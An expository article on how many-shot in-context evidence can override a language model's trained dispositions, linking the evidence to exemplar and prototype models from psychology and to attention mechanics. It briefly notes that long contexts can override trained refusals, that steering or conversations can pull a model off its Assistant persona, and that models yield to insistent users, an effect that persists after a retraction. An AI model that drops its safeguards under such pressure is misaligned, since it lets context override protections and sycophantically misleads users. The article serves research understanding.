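# When long in-context evidence changes a language model's concepts and overrides its training

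## Trained dispositions and learning from context

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Training sets the network's weights, which are the numbers inside it, and so gives the model many tendencies, such as using words in their usual sense, refusing dangerous requests, and stating certain values when asked. *In-context learning* is a change in the model's behaviour caused by the text it is processing, while the weights stay fixed. That text usually agrees with what the model learned in training, but when the two conflict, a long enough text can override the training.

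Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested a simple case in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, a series of sentences from financial news, each labelled Positive, Neutral or Negative. They rotated the labels in the same way throughout, so that a sentence about rising profits might be labelled Negative. After a few examples the model still favoured the ordinary label for a new sentence, but after many more it favoured the rotated one. The examples did not change the model's weights, so it would label good news Positive again if given a new prompt without them.

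Each labelled sentence in the prompt is a *shot*, and a *many-shot* prompt holds dozens to thousands of them. Labelling good news Positive is a *trained disposition*, a tendency that training put in the weights. *Override* occurs when the response supported by the context is more probable than the trained one. The *crossover point*, $N^*$, is the number of shots at which the two responses are equally probable.

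Some models do not reliably follow in-context evidence that contradicts their training. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models that had seen film reviews with reversed labels gave the reversed label about half the time, which is chance level with two options.

### Weights and context

Models work on *tokens*, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. To write a reply, a model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In a chat, special tokens mark where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins.

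The *context window* is the text, measured in tokens, that a model can draw on at once, including its own reply. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, likens it in its documentation to a "working memory", separate from the text used in training. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, ran their own reversed-label tests on models that accepted only a few thousand tokens. When the examples filled the window, the model was still less certain of reversed labels than of ordinary ones. Windows have since grown much larger. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists one of a million tokens, which Anthropic compares to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. At fifty tokens per example, it would hold 20,000 examples.

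Training sets a model's weights in two stages. In *pretraining*, an optimisation procedure adjusts billions of weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a huge collection of text. Word meanings and factual knowledge come mainly from this stage. Kossen and colleagues use the term "pre-training preference" for the predictions a model makes without examples in its prompt. *Post-training* then adjusts the same weights further, using sample conversations and ratings of the model's replies. Most refusals and the manner of a helpful assistant come from this second stage.

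Developers can also change a disposition later by *fine-tuning*, which means training the model's weights further on a new task. This can work when examples in the context do not. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) compares the two methods on a puzzle in which the model must judge whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with the answers Yes and No swapped. The model did badly when it only had examples in the context, and much better after fine-tuning. The drawback is that fine-tuning removes or weakens the old disposition in every later conversation.

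### Layers, attention and activations

The network turns each token into a *vector*, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of *layers*. Each layer has two main parts. *Attention* adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, weighting those tokens by relevance. A feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. The vectors that the layers produce are the model's *activations*, and the vector for a given piece of text is its *representation*. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the last layer's vector.

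Attention is the only part that carries information from one position to another, so whatever the shots do to the answer, they do through attention. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, worked out what this amounts to in terms of weights. Let $A(x)$ be the output of attention for a query token $x$ on its own, and $A(C,x)$ its output when the context $C$ comes first. The feed-forward network begins by multiplying this output by a weight matrix $W$. Then

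$$W A(C,x) = (W + \Delta W)\,A(x), \qquad \Delta W = \frac{W\,[A(C,x) - A(x)]\,A(x)^{T}}{\|A(x)\|^2}.$$

The left side is the computation the model performs, with the examples present and the weights unchanged. The right side gives the same result with no examples and slightly different weights. In this sense, a context acts like a small, temporary round of training. But $\Delta W$ depends on the query token, and the model never computes or stores it. The identity also holds for any context, including gibberish, and even for a network with random weights, so it does not by itself show that a model runs a sensible learning procedure on its examples.

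### Log-odds and negative log-likelihood

Studies of override need a measure of how far a model leans towards one answer over another. The *log-odds* between two answers is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

- If the rotated label has probability 0.9 and the ordinary one 0.1, the log-odds are $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$; at equal probabilities they are 0.

*Negative log-likelihood* concerns a single answer. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it, so a low value means that the model expected the answer:

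- An answer with probability 0.05 has a negative log-likelihood of $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$; at probability 0.5 it is about 0.7.

Counting how often the model gives the rotated label can miss a shift toward that label, because the count records only the model's top answer. Suppose there are two possible labels and the probability of the rotated one rises from 0.02 to 0.45. The model's first choice and its accuracy don't change, but the log-odds rise from -3.9 to -0.2, close to the point where the rotated label becomes the first choice. Kossen and colleagues found a similar pattern with ordinary labels, where accuracy levelled off after relatively few examples while the probabilities kept improving.

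Log-odds also make sudden changes easier to understand. Suppose a model's log-odds of giving the new response start at -6 and rise by 0.1 with every shot. The probability of that response is about 5% after 30 shots, 50% after 60, and 95% after 90. Somebody who watched only the answers would see almost no change for 30 shots and then a swift reversal, though each shot added the same amount. Real models are less regular, and in the fits by Bigelow and colleagues later shots add less than earlier ones.

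### Probes, steering and principal components

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier fitted to a model's activations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) built one for factuality. They wrote yes/no questions, paired each with both possible answers, recorded the activations at the answer token, and fitted a logistic regression to tell the true answers from the false ones. The regression gives each dimension of the activations a weight, and together these weights define a *concept direction*. The probe's reading is how far a new activation lies along this direction. A model's character may also have such a direction. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) connect the default persona of chat models to one, and they report that both deliberate prompting and certain ordinary conversations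 can move a model away from the Assistant end of it.

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract information from the activations, but not that the model uses it. One way to test whether it does is *steering*, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. Bigelow and colleagues made their vectors by averaging the activations over two contrasting sets of examples, such as answers that fit a psychopathic persona and answers that do not, and subtracting one average from the other. They then added a multiple of the vector at a single layer. For moderate multiples, the log-odds of the persona's answer rose roughly in proportion to the multiple. Very large multiples disrupted the model's behaviour, and its answers fell to chance.

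*Principal component analysis* finds the direction along which activation vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. It needs no labels or contrasting sets. Researchers often plot the vectors along the first two directions, because a space of several thousand dimensions can't be viewed directly. The feature that varies most in the sample may be the concept of interest or something incidental, such as text length.

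### Answer, representation and disposition

The claim that a context has changed a model's concept of something is ambiguous. It can mean that the context changed the model's answer, its internal representation, or the disposition it returns to once the context is gone. A context can change one of these without changing the others.

A model's answer can change while much of the processing behind it stays the same. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave GPT-J, an older open model, examples with consistently wrong labels. Its accuracy averaged 37% over 14 classification datasets, against 66% after correct examples. When they took the prediction from the sixteenth layer and skipped the later ones, accuracy after the wrong examples rose to 48%. So the middle layers favoured the right answers more than the final output did, and the late layers caused a good part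 of the drop in accuracy.

Lampinen and colleagues found something similar with a cruder prompt. They told Gemma 3, an open model from Google, that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of inverted answers. Its accuracy on general factual questions dropped from 99% to 12%. A probe fitted on ordinary prompts to separate true from false also failed on the opposite-day prompts. When they included opposite-day prompts in the fitting, they found a direction that separated true from false in both settings. This is weaker evidence than it may look, because they selected the direction for this property, but it does show that the model still represented the distinction while giving inverted answers.

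A model's representations can also change without its answers changing to match. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on a hidden grid or line and showed models long sequences that stepped between neighbouring words. The models' representations of the words gradually came to match the hidden layout. The models reliably continued the sequence with a valid neighbour when it was part of their own unfinished reply. They struggled when the same sequence was in the user's message, separated from the reply by a few marker tokens, although their representations matched the layout just as well. Lepori and colleagues call a representation *deployable* in a context if it plays a causal part in the response, and *inert* if an observer can decode it but the model does not use it. By that definition, much of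 what these models had learned from the sequences was inert.

A model's trained disposition remains even when context overrides it. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, had a simulated user argue with growing insistence for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then withdraw the pressure in various ways. The study compared each result with the model's response to the same question in a clean context. On a set of hard academic questions, Mistral-7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.09 in the clean context, 0.92 under pressure, and still 0.75 after a request to ignore everything the user had argued. Across seven models and two sets of questions, such a request restored the clean behaviour in only two of the fourteen model and question-set pairs, while deleting the argument from the context restored it in all of them.

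That last result is close to guaranteed, because a model with fixed weights always gives the same probabilities for the same text, so deleting the argument from the context also removes its influence. The failure of the spoken reset is more informative, because it means that a retraction does not cancel the text it retracts. In the five pairs with the largest residue, the wrong answer was on average 0.46 more probable after the reset than in a clean context. Deleting the most insistent message reduced this difference to 0.41, and deleting the next as well reduced it to 0.28. The difference reached zero only when all of the pressure was deleted. The deleted turns also included the model's own earlier replies, in many of which it had presumably given in to the user, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the user's claims from the effect of the model's agreement with them.

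## Exemplar and prototype models of human categorization

Like language models, people learn labels from examples and start with expectations that the examples may contradict. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning since the 1960s, mostly with small artificial categories, and have built formal models that turn a set of labelled examples into a probability for each label. A *prototype model* compares a new item with one summary of each category, while an *exemplar model* compares it with every stored example. The two models make different predictions about how many examples in a language model's context it takes to override a trained disposition, and which other answers change with it.

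### Prototypes

Philosophers long thought of a category as a group of things that share a defining feature. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that some categories have no such feature. Card games, ball games and ring-a-ring-a-roses resemble one another in various ways, but no obvious feature is common to all games. As Zubek and Kuncheva recount in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (2018), psychologists then began to treat categories as graded, with some members more central than others. Michael Posner and Steven Keele ran early experiments on this in 1968, and Eleanor Rosch followed in the 1970s.

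Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths (2024), in *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning*, describe a *prototype* as a summary with the same structure as a category member, whose features are frequent, average or otherwise representative. No real member has to match it. Stephen Reed's 1972 prototype model assigns a new item to the category with the closest prototype.

*A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1977 experiment by Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth that shows the kind of result that made this idea attractive. Participants sorted 132 cards describing fictional people into one of two clubs or neither, and got feedback on each card. They later did best on the most typical profile of each club, although no training card had shown it, and did worse the more a card departed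 from that profile. The ranking was the same whether or not participants had read a description of the typical profiles beforehand.

This doesn't prove that people store a prototype. The typical profile is close to many of the training cards, so someone who remembered only those cards would also find it easy.

### Exemplars

Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer built a model on that second possibility in 1978, the *context model*, and Robert Nosofsky extended it in the 1980s into the *generalized context model*. It stores every example with its label and computes no summary. To classify item $i$, it first measures the distance to each stored example $j$, adding up the differences on each feature $k$:

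$$d_{ij} = \sum_k w_k\,|x_{ik} - x_{jk}|.$$

The *attention weights* $w_k$ sum to 1, and a feature with a large weight matters more. The model then converts distance into similarity and adds up the similarities within each category:

$$s_{ij} = e^{-c\,d_{ij}}, \qquad P(A \mid i) = \frac{\sum_{j \in A} s_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in A} s_{ij} + \sum_{j \in B} s_{ij}}.$$

The last expression is the *choice rule*. The *sensitivity* $c$ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. If $c$ is large, only examples nearly identical to the item being categorized count. If $c$ is zero, every example counts equally, so the model just compares the number of examples in each category.

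Each mismatch multiplies the similarity by a factor below 1, because the exponential of a sum is a product. If one mismatch reduces the similarity to 0.2, two equal mismatches reduce it to 0.04. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* points out that two items are therefore highly similar only if they match on all the features that receive attention.

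A prototype model can use the same distances and the same exponential, with one point per category in place of many. Zubek and Kuncheva argue that, from a technical standpoint, the number of points is the only difference between the two theories. It is enough to produce opposite predictions. Medin and Schaffer's second experiment used geometric figures with four two-valued features: form, size, colour and position. Written as strings of ones and zeros, the training items were:

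- **Category A:** 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111
- **Category B:** 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000

The prototypes are 1111 for category A and 0000 for category B. Item 1110 shares three features with the A prototype, and 1010 shares only two of those three, so a prototype model can never predict higher accuracy on 1010, however it weights the features. Item 1010 differs by one feature from two other A items and from no B item, while 1110 differs by one feature from one other A item and two B items. With equal attention to every feature and similarity multiplied by 0.2 for each mismatch, the exemplar formula gives 1010 a 92% chance of the correct label and 1110 a 76% chance. People were more accurate on 1010.

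Exemplar models also keep information that averaging loses, such as how much the members of a category vary. Watermelons vary in size more than basketballs do, so a sphere halfway between the two typical sizes is more likely to be a watermelon. A model that stored only the two average sizes would have no basis for choosing, because the sphere is equally far from both.

Critics replied that the evidence for exemplar models came from unusual categories. Researchers have reused Medin and Schaffer's nine items in more than 30 experiments, and people find them very hard to learn. Zubek and Kuncheva report that in one experiment only 36 of 96 participants got through all nine without an error in 32 attempts. With so few items and so little pattern, memorising them may be the only workable strategy. Rosch had also doubted that people store everything they meet and consult all of it for each judgement.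 *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain* partly answers the complaint about artificial materials. Participants learned to classify types of rock, and the exemplar model still fitted better, even though the large categories and delayed tests should have favoured prototypes.

### The apparent shift from prototypes to exemplars

Most of these experiments tested people only after long training. Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, looked at how classification changed during training. Their items were six-letter nonsense words with two possible letters in each position. One pair of prototypes was *gafuzi* and *wysero*. In the more revealing condition, each category had seven words: the prototype, five words that differed from it by one letter, and one *exception* that shared five letters with the opposite prototype. For example, *wysezo*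 would belong to the *gafuzi* category.

A prototype model categorizes each word by a weighted sum of its letters, and no such sum can sort all of these words correctly. *Gafuri* and *wysezo* belong to the same category but share no letters, so any weighting that puts one in the right category puts the other in the wrong one. An exemplar model can sort them all correctly because each word is its own closest match.

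In the second experiment, 16 people classified these 14 words 40 times each, with feedback. Smith and Minda divided the 560 trials into ten segments and fitted both models to each person in each segment. They measured error as the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual response rates. Over the first three segments, the average error was 0.47 for the prototype model and 0.56 for the exemplar model. Over the last three, it was 0.65 for the prototype model and 0.30 for the exemplar model.

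The exceptions account for much of the early difference. For more than 200 trials, people improved rapidly on the prototypes but not at all on the exceptions, even after receiving feedback on each exception 16 times. They put the exceptions in the wrong category about as consistently as they put ordinary words in the right one. Smith and Minda tried 3,000 random settings of the exemplar model, and none reproduced this pattern. Settings that got the exceptions wrong as often as people did were worse than people on the prototypes, by 19% on average, and settings that matched people on the prototypes were better than people on the exceptions, by 44%. Later in training, people learned the exceptions and performed at a level that no setting of the prototype model could match.

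Whether the prototype model fits better early on depends on the categories. It had an early advantage in three of four conditions with larger, well-separated categories. It never had one when each category contained four words that only weakly resembled each other, and by the end its error was more than five times that of the exemplar model. Participants also differed in the first experiment, where only some had made the transition by the end of training. *Are there representational shifts during category learning?* (2002) likewise reports individual differences in how people generalised to new items.

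A single system can produce this kind of shift. MacLellan and colleagues reproduced it with a program that stores examples in a tree, with single examples at the leaves and summaries of groups at the higher nodes. The timing of the shift depended on a smoothing parameter, which acts like imaginary earlier observations spread evenly over all feature values. With the parameter at 2, the program misclassified the exceptions at first and learned them later, but with the parameter below 0.6, it classified them correctly from the first segment.

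Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, seem to pass through the early prototype phase quickly. In *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on thousands of category-learning tasks, fixed its weights, and gave it Smith and Minda's task. The exemplar model fitted the transformer's choices better from the second segment on, whereas the prototype model fitted people's choices better for the first five segments. In a replication of the same task, Claude 2, a 2023 language model from Anthropic, was entirely exemplar-based after the second segment. One plausible reason is that a transformer has the earlier examples in its context and does not need to memorise them over many repetitions.

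### A memorizer that seems to learn classes first

Jian and Manning (2026) concluded that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, tends to learn abstract classes of verbs before it learns how verbs within a class differ. They tracked what the model predicted after various verbs during training. Its predictions after verbs of giving, such as *give* and *sell*, separated from those after verbs of motion, such as *go* and *walk*, about 50 training steps before its predictions for verbs within a class began to differ. A simple model based on word counts showed the opposite order.

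Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, tested that inference on simulated learners that could not learn classes at all. Each learner kept a separate tally for each of 71 verbs and shared nothing between them. After $n$ observations of verb $v$, its estimate for the next word $t$ was

$$\hat P_v(t) = \frac{\text{count}(t) + k}{n + kV},$$

where $V = 1000$ is the size of the vocabulary and $k$ is a smoothing constant. It is as though the learner had already seen every word $k$ times after every verb. With $k$ at 0.1 or below, differences between individual verbs appeared first in 98 to 99% of runs. At 0.5 the two orders were about equally common. At 1, the classes appeared first in 70% of runs and the individual differences in 17%, with ties and failures making up the rest.

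The cause is partly how Jian and Manning defined the two events. Their test for classes requires verbs to be further from the other class than from their own, however small the distances. Their test for individual differences requires the distances to reach a fixed size. Heavy smoothing keeps all the distances small for a long time, so the learner passes the class test first. With light smoothing, the first few words after each verb push the tallies far apart, so the learner passes the test for individual differences immediately.

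Houghton and Kapatsinski's result means that if a language model shows a broad change before a specific one as its context grows, that order alone is no evidence that it has formed a prototype. They do not claim that GPT-2 is a memorizer, and their simulated verbs are much simpler than real ones. Their result also does not undo that of Smith and Minda, which rests on a pattern of errors that the basic exemplar model could not produce at any setting they tried.

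### Prior knowledge as earlier examples

The basic versions of both models start without prior expectations about the categories. Flannagan, Fried and Holyoak (1986) objected that every leading theory made learning depend only on the examples presented. This is a serious gap for the study of override, in which new evidence conflicts with prior expectations.

Evan Heit's *integration model*, published in 1993 and 1994, fills it in a simple way. When people learn about a new category, they recall examples from related categories they already know, and pool these with the new ones. Heit, in *Belief Revision in Models of Category Learning* (1995), starts from the formula

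$$P_N = \frac{Np + Gq}{N + G}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of new examples and $p$ the proportion of them that have some property, while $G$ is the number of earlier examples that come to mind and $q$ the proportion of those that have it. In Heit's illustration, an American tourist expects 90% of the people in a European city to be unfriendly, but only three of the first ten are. If the expectation counts as ten earlier examples, the new estimate is $(3 + 9)/20$, or 60%. If three of the next ten people are also unfriendly, the estimate falls to 50%. That is still 20 percentage points above the 30% the tourist has observed, even though the new examples outnumber the earlier ones two to one.

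Heit tested the model on 42 students, who read descriptions of people in a fictional city in Illinois. Some pairs of traits fitted expectations, such as being shy and avoiding parties, and others did not. After 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 descriptions per category, the students estimated how often the traits went together. Their bias is the difference between their estimates for expected and unexpected pairs that had occurred equally often:

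| Examples per category | Students' bias | Integration model | Network with fixed learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The integration model in the table adds one parameter, $s$, to the formula above to account for confusions in memory. An example without the property still counts as a fraction $s$ of an example with it. Adding $s$ halved the formula's average error. In the best fit, $s$ was 0.23 and $G$ was 4.73, so the students' expectations counted as much as about five examples.

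The network in the last column does worse because it corrects its estimate by the same fraction after every example, and so gradually loses its starting point. In the pooling formula, each new example moves the estimate by a fraction $1/(G+N)$ of the remaining gap. This fraction shrinks as examples accumulate, and earlier examples never drop out. In experiments reported in *Prior knowledge and exemplar similarity in category learning*, prior knowledge had more effect when people trained on few examples than on many, which also agrees with pooling. Pure pooling may still be too simple for a category that changes partway through. Heit cites work by Elliott and Anderson in which an exemplar model fitted such cases better once older examples could fade, though the participants may also have ignored old examples on purpose.

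For a language model, $G$ can stand for the strength of a trained disposition, measured in shots. Using this unit does not imply that the weights store a list of training examples that the model looks up.

### Retrieval as approximate Bayesian inference

Under certain conditions, pooling old and new examples approximates the ideal calculation, *Bayesian inference*. A reasoner starts with a *prior*, the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence, and multiplies it by the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true. Rescaling the results gives the *posterior*. However, there may be far too many hypotheses to go through.

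Shi, Griffiths and colleagues (2010), in *Exemplar models as a mechanism for performing Bayesian inference*, showed that an exemplar model can stand in for this calculation. Suppose somebody hears an unclear speech sound $x$ and wants to know some property $f$ of the sound that the speaker intended. Statisticians have a shortcut called *importance sampling*. Draw a manageable number of possible sounds $x_1, \dots, x_m$ from the prior, then average their properties, weighting each by its likelihood:

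$$E[f \mid x] \approx \frac{\sum_j f(x_j)\,p(x \mid x_j)}{\sum_j p(x \mid x_j)}.$$

An exemplar model computes the same weighted average, with the similarity $s(x, x_j)$ in place of the likelihood. The two agree if the stored examples are a fair sample from the prior and similarity is proportional to likelihood. Setting $f$ to 1 for examples of category A and 0 for all others recovers the choice rule. The model does not need to store the prior separately, because common things leave more examples in memory than rare ones. In simulations of speech perception, prediction and other tasks, Shi and colleagues found that a few exemplars were often enough to match human performance.

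The approximation is poor when the evidence points to something very unlikely under the prior. Few stored examples are then close to it, and those few receive nearly all the weight, so the estimate becomes unstable. Override has this problem, at least at first, because the contrary shots describe a situation that was rare in training. However, the shots also help by adding new examples in the right region. Attention in a transformer is a similar weighted average, so the exemplar model is a natural first guess about in-context learning.

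### The crossover point in each model

A made-up case shows how the two models differ. Suppose the old response has a stored strength of 20, which is the summed similarity of all the earlier experience that supports it. The context then supplies $N$ shots that support a new response, all at the same scaled distance $c \cdot d$ from the question. In the exemplar model each shot adds $e^{-c \cdot d}$ to the new response, so

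$$\text{odds} = \frac{N e^{-c \cdot d}}{20}, \qquad N^* = 20\,e^{c \cdot d}.$$

As $c \cdot d$ rises from 0.5 to 2, the amount each shot adds falls from about 0.61 to about 0.14, and the number of shots needed for override rises from about 33 to about 148.

In the prototype model, the concept is a point on a line where 0 is its old meaning and 1 is its new one. It starts at 0 with a prior weight of 20, and every shot lies at 1. The average after $N$ shots is $N/(20+N)$, which is Heit's formula with $G = 20$, $q = 0$ and $p = 1$. It reaches 0.2 after 5 shots and 0.5 after 20. When it passes 0.5, the answers to all questions that depend on the concept change together, whether or not the questions resemble the shots.

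| Scaled distance from shots to question | Crossover, exemplar model | Crossover, prototype model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 20 |
| 1 | 54 | 20 |
| 2 | 148 | 20 |
| 4 | 1,092 | 20 |

The exemplar model also predicts the shape of the change. Its odds are proportional to $N$, so the log-odds rise with the logarithm of $N$:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln N - c \cdot d - \ln 20 = \ln N - \ln N^*.$$

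Each doubling of the number of shots adds about 0.69 to the log-odds. The probability of the new response therefore changes much more gradually than it would if every shot added equally to the log-odds. In the earlier example of equal additions, the probability rose from 5% to 95% between 30 and 90 shots. An exemplar model with the same crossover point, 60 shots, reaches 5% after about three shots and 95% after 1,140. Some versions of the model raise the summed similarities to a power $\gamma$ before comparing them. If the stored strength is raised to the same power, the log-odds become $\gamma(\ln N - \ln N^*)$, so $\gamma$ changes how steep the transition is but not where it crosses over.

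Growth with $\log N$ is consistent with both models. If the prototype's position is also the probability of the new response, the odds of that response are $N/20$, as in the exemplar model at distance zero. To distinguish the models, an experimenter has to vary the questions or the shots themselves, as well as the number of shots.

### Where the predictions differ

One test is to ask the model about items at various distances from the shots. In the exemplar model, override is local, so it comes first for questions that closely resemble the shots and much later, or never within the available context, for distant ones. A plot of $\ln N^*$ against distance should be a straight line with slope $c$. In the prototype model, the change is global and the line is flat. A fuller prototype model would let items near the boundary change sooner, since a smaller shift is enough to change them, but similarity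 to particular shots would still make no difference. A steep line is therefore good evidence against a pure prototype model. A flat line is weaker evidence against the exemplar model, because a very small $c$ would also make the line nearly flat.

Variety among the shots matters in the exemplar model too. Suppose there are two topics, and each shot lies at a scaled distance of 0.5 from questions on its own topic and 2 from questions on the other. If all the shots concern one topic, crossover takes 33 shots for questions on that topic and 148 for questions on the other. If half the shots concern each topic, the average shot has a similarity of 0.37 to questions on either one, and crossover takes about 54 shots for both. Mixing the topics therefore delays override on the first topic but greatly speeds it up on the second. A prototype model uses only the average of the shots, so a varied set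 and a uniform set with the same average should have the same effect.

The models also make different predictions about exceptions, as they did for Smith and Minda's words. Suppose the context includes ten extra shots that keep the old answer for one item. In the exemplar model, these shots raise the old response's strength for that item from 20 to 30, which moves its crossover point from 33 to 49. They add less than 0.2 to the old response's strength for an item at a scaled distance of 4, so that item's crossover point hardly moves. An exemplar model could therefore learn a new rule together with its exceptions. In the prototype model, the same ten shots pull the shared average back towards the old meaning and delay override from 20 shots to 30 for every item. Once the average passes the midpoint, the response to every item changes, including the exception.

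## How a transformer uses the examples in its context

A transformer has parts that resemble both the exemplar and prototype models in psychology. Attention takes a similarity-weighted average over the context, much as an exemplar model does over its stored examples. Researchers have also found single activations that can replace a whole set of examples, as a prototype would.

### Attention as an exemplar model

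Each attention layer contains several *heads*, which work in parallel. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a *query* $q$, a *key* $k$ and a *value* $v$. It then compares the current token's query with the key of every token $j$ so far, and adds up the values in proportion to the match:

$$\text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{\beta\, q \cdot k_j}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\, q \cdot k_i}}.$$

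The dot product $q \cdot k_j$ is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The scaling constant $\beta$ is fixed. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) presents attention as a soft dictionary lookup. An ordinary lookup returns only the entry whose key matches, while attention returns a blend of all the entries, weighted by how well their keys match.

The squared distance between query and key is $\|q\|^2 + \|k_j\|^2 - 2\,q \cdot k_j$, so

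$$e^{\beta\, q \cdot k_j} = e^{\beta \|q\|^2/2}\; e^{\beta \|k_j\|^2/2}\; e^{-\beta \|q - k_j\|^2/2}.$$

The first factor is the same for every token, so it cancels in $a_j$. If all the keys have the same length, the second cancels too, and

$$a_j = \frac{e^{-\beta \|q - k_j\|^2/2}}{\sum_i e^{-\beta \|q - k_i\|^2/2}}.$$

The weight is now a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, function of distance. *Online Vector Quantized Attention* (2026) gives this derivation for queries and keys of equal length. Statisticians call the resulting average *kernel regression*. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) notes that the width of the bell is the square root of the softmax temperature, where the temperature here is $1/\beta$. So $\beta$ plays the same role as the sensitivity $c$ in an exemplar model, except that similarity here depends on squared distance.

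For example, suppose $\beta = 4$, every vector has length 1, and the keys of three shots have dot products of 0.9, 0.5 and 0 with the query. Their squared distances from the query are then 0.2, 1 and 2, and both formulas give weights of 0.81, 0.16 and 0.02. If the value is 1 for a shot with the new label and 0 for a shot with the old one, the head computes the choice rule from the exemplar model. When only the first shot has the new label, the output is 0.81.

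*In-Context Exemplars as Clues to Retrieving from Large Associative Memory* (Zhao, 2023) arrives at the same formula from the Hopfield network, a model of memory that completes a partial cue from stored patterns. Here too, a pattern that occurs several times in the context contributes several times to the result.

### Where the match breaks

The keys in a real model can differ in length. With $\beta = 4$, a key of length 1.2 gets about 2.4 times the weight of a key of length 1 at the same distance. This is a mild problem, because an exemplar model can also let some memories be stronger than others.

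A transformer also learns which inputs to treat as similar. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) contrasts ordinary kernel regression, which uses geometric distance between inputs, with attention, which learns a similarity measure that helps predict the answers. A researcher's measure of similarity may therefore be a poor guide to which examples matter. Zhao gave Codex, an OpenAI model, 20 examples and asked it to work out the grammatical structure of sentences. Choosing the examples closest in meaning to the test sentence, instead of random ones, raised the score from 71.2 to 72.1 on general English text but lowered it from 58.4 to 57.4 on biomedical text. Choosing examples that had helped with many other sentences raised the scores to 73.9 and 63.0.

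A bigger difference is that attention weights always sum to 1 over all the tokens in the context, including instructions and punctuation. A head therefore returns an average, where an exemplar model compares totals. If the context contained only identical shots, the head's output would be the same after 5 shots as after 500. The number of shots matters because they compete with other text. If each of $N$ shots has similarity $s$ to the query and the other tokens have a total similarity of $S$, the share of attention on the shots is

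$$\frac{Ns}{Ns + S}.$$

With $s = 1$ and $S = 20$, the share is 0.5 after 20 shots and 0.83 after 100. Heit's pooling formula gives the same curve, but here the 20 measures competing text in the prompt, not training.

The trained disposition acts separately, through the weights. As a toy model, suppose that it contributes -6 to the log-odds of the new response, and that the shots contribute 10 times their share of attention. The log-odds then reach zero, the crossover point, at 30 shots. If the shots contribute only 5 times their share, the log-odds never rise above -1, so no number of shots can override the training. In the exemplar model of the previous section, by contrast, enough shots always override it.

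A whole network is more complicated than either version. It has many heads, each with its own measure of similarity, and its later layers compare vectors that already mix information from many tokens. A late head may retrieve a summary of several examples rather than a single one. So even if every head worked like an exemplar model, the network as a whole might not.

### The induction circuit

The best-understood use of attention to learn from context is the *induction circuit*, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied at Anthropic. It needs two heads in different layers. Suppose the context is the sequence *dax red wug blue dax*, where *dax* and *wug* are made-up words and each word is one token:

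1. A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the vector of the next one. The vector for *red* now records that *dax* came before it, and the vector for *blue* records that *wug* did.
2. At the final *dax*, an *induction head* in a later layer looks for positions whose record matches the current token. It finds *red*.
3. The induction head copies what it found, which raises the probability that the next token is *red*.

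The circuit works for any pair of tokens, so the model doesn't need to have seen *dax red* in training. If *dax* had occurred three times, followed twice by *red* and once by *blue*, an ideal induction head would give *red* two thirds of the weight. Such a head is an exemplar model with very high sensitivity, because it counts only exact matches.

Sentences about company profits rarely repeat word for word, so an exact-match circuit would be of little use on them. Olsson and colleagues proposed that larger models have a "fuzzy" version, which matches tokens with similar meanings, and that such circuits account for most in-context learning. They found that induction heads form in a short period early in training, just as models become much better at using earlier text. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement also came at that time. Their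 evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

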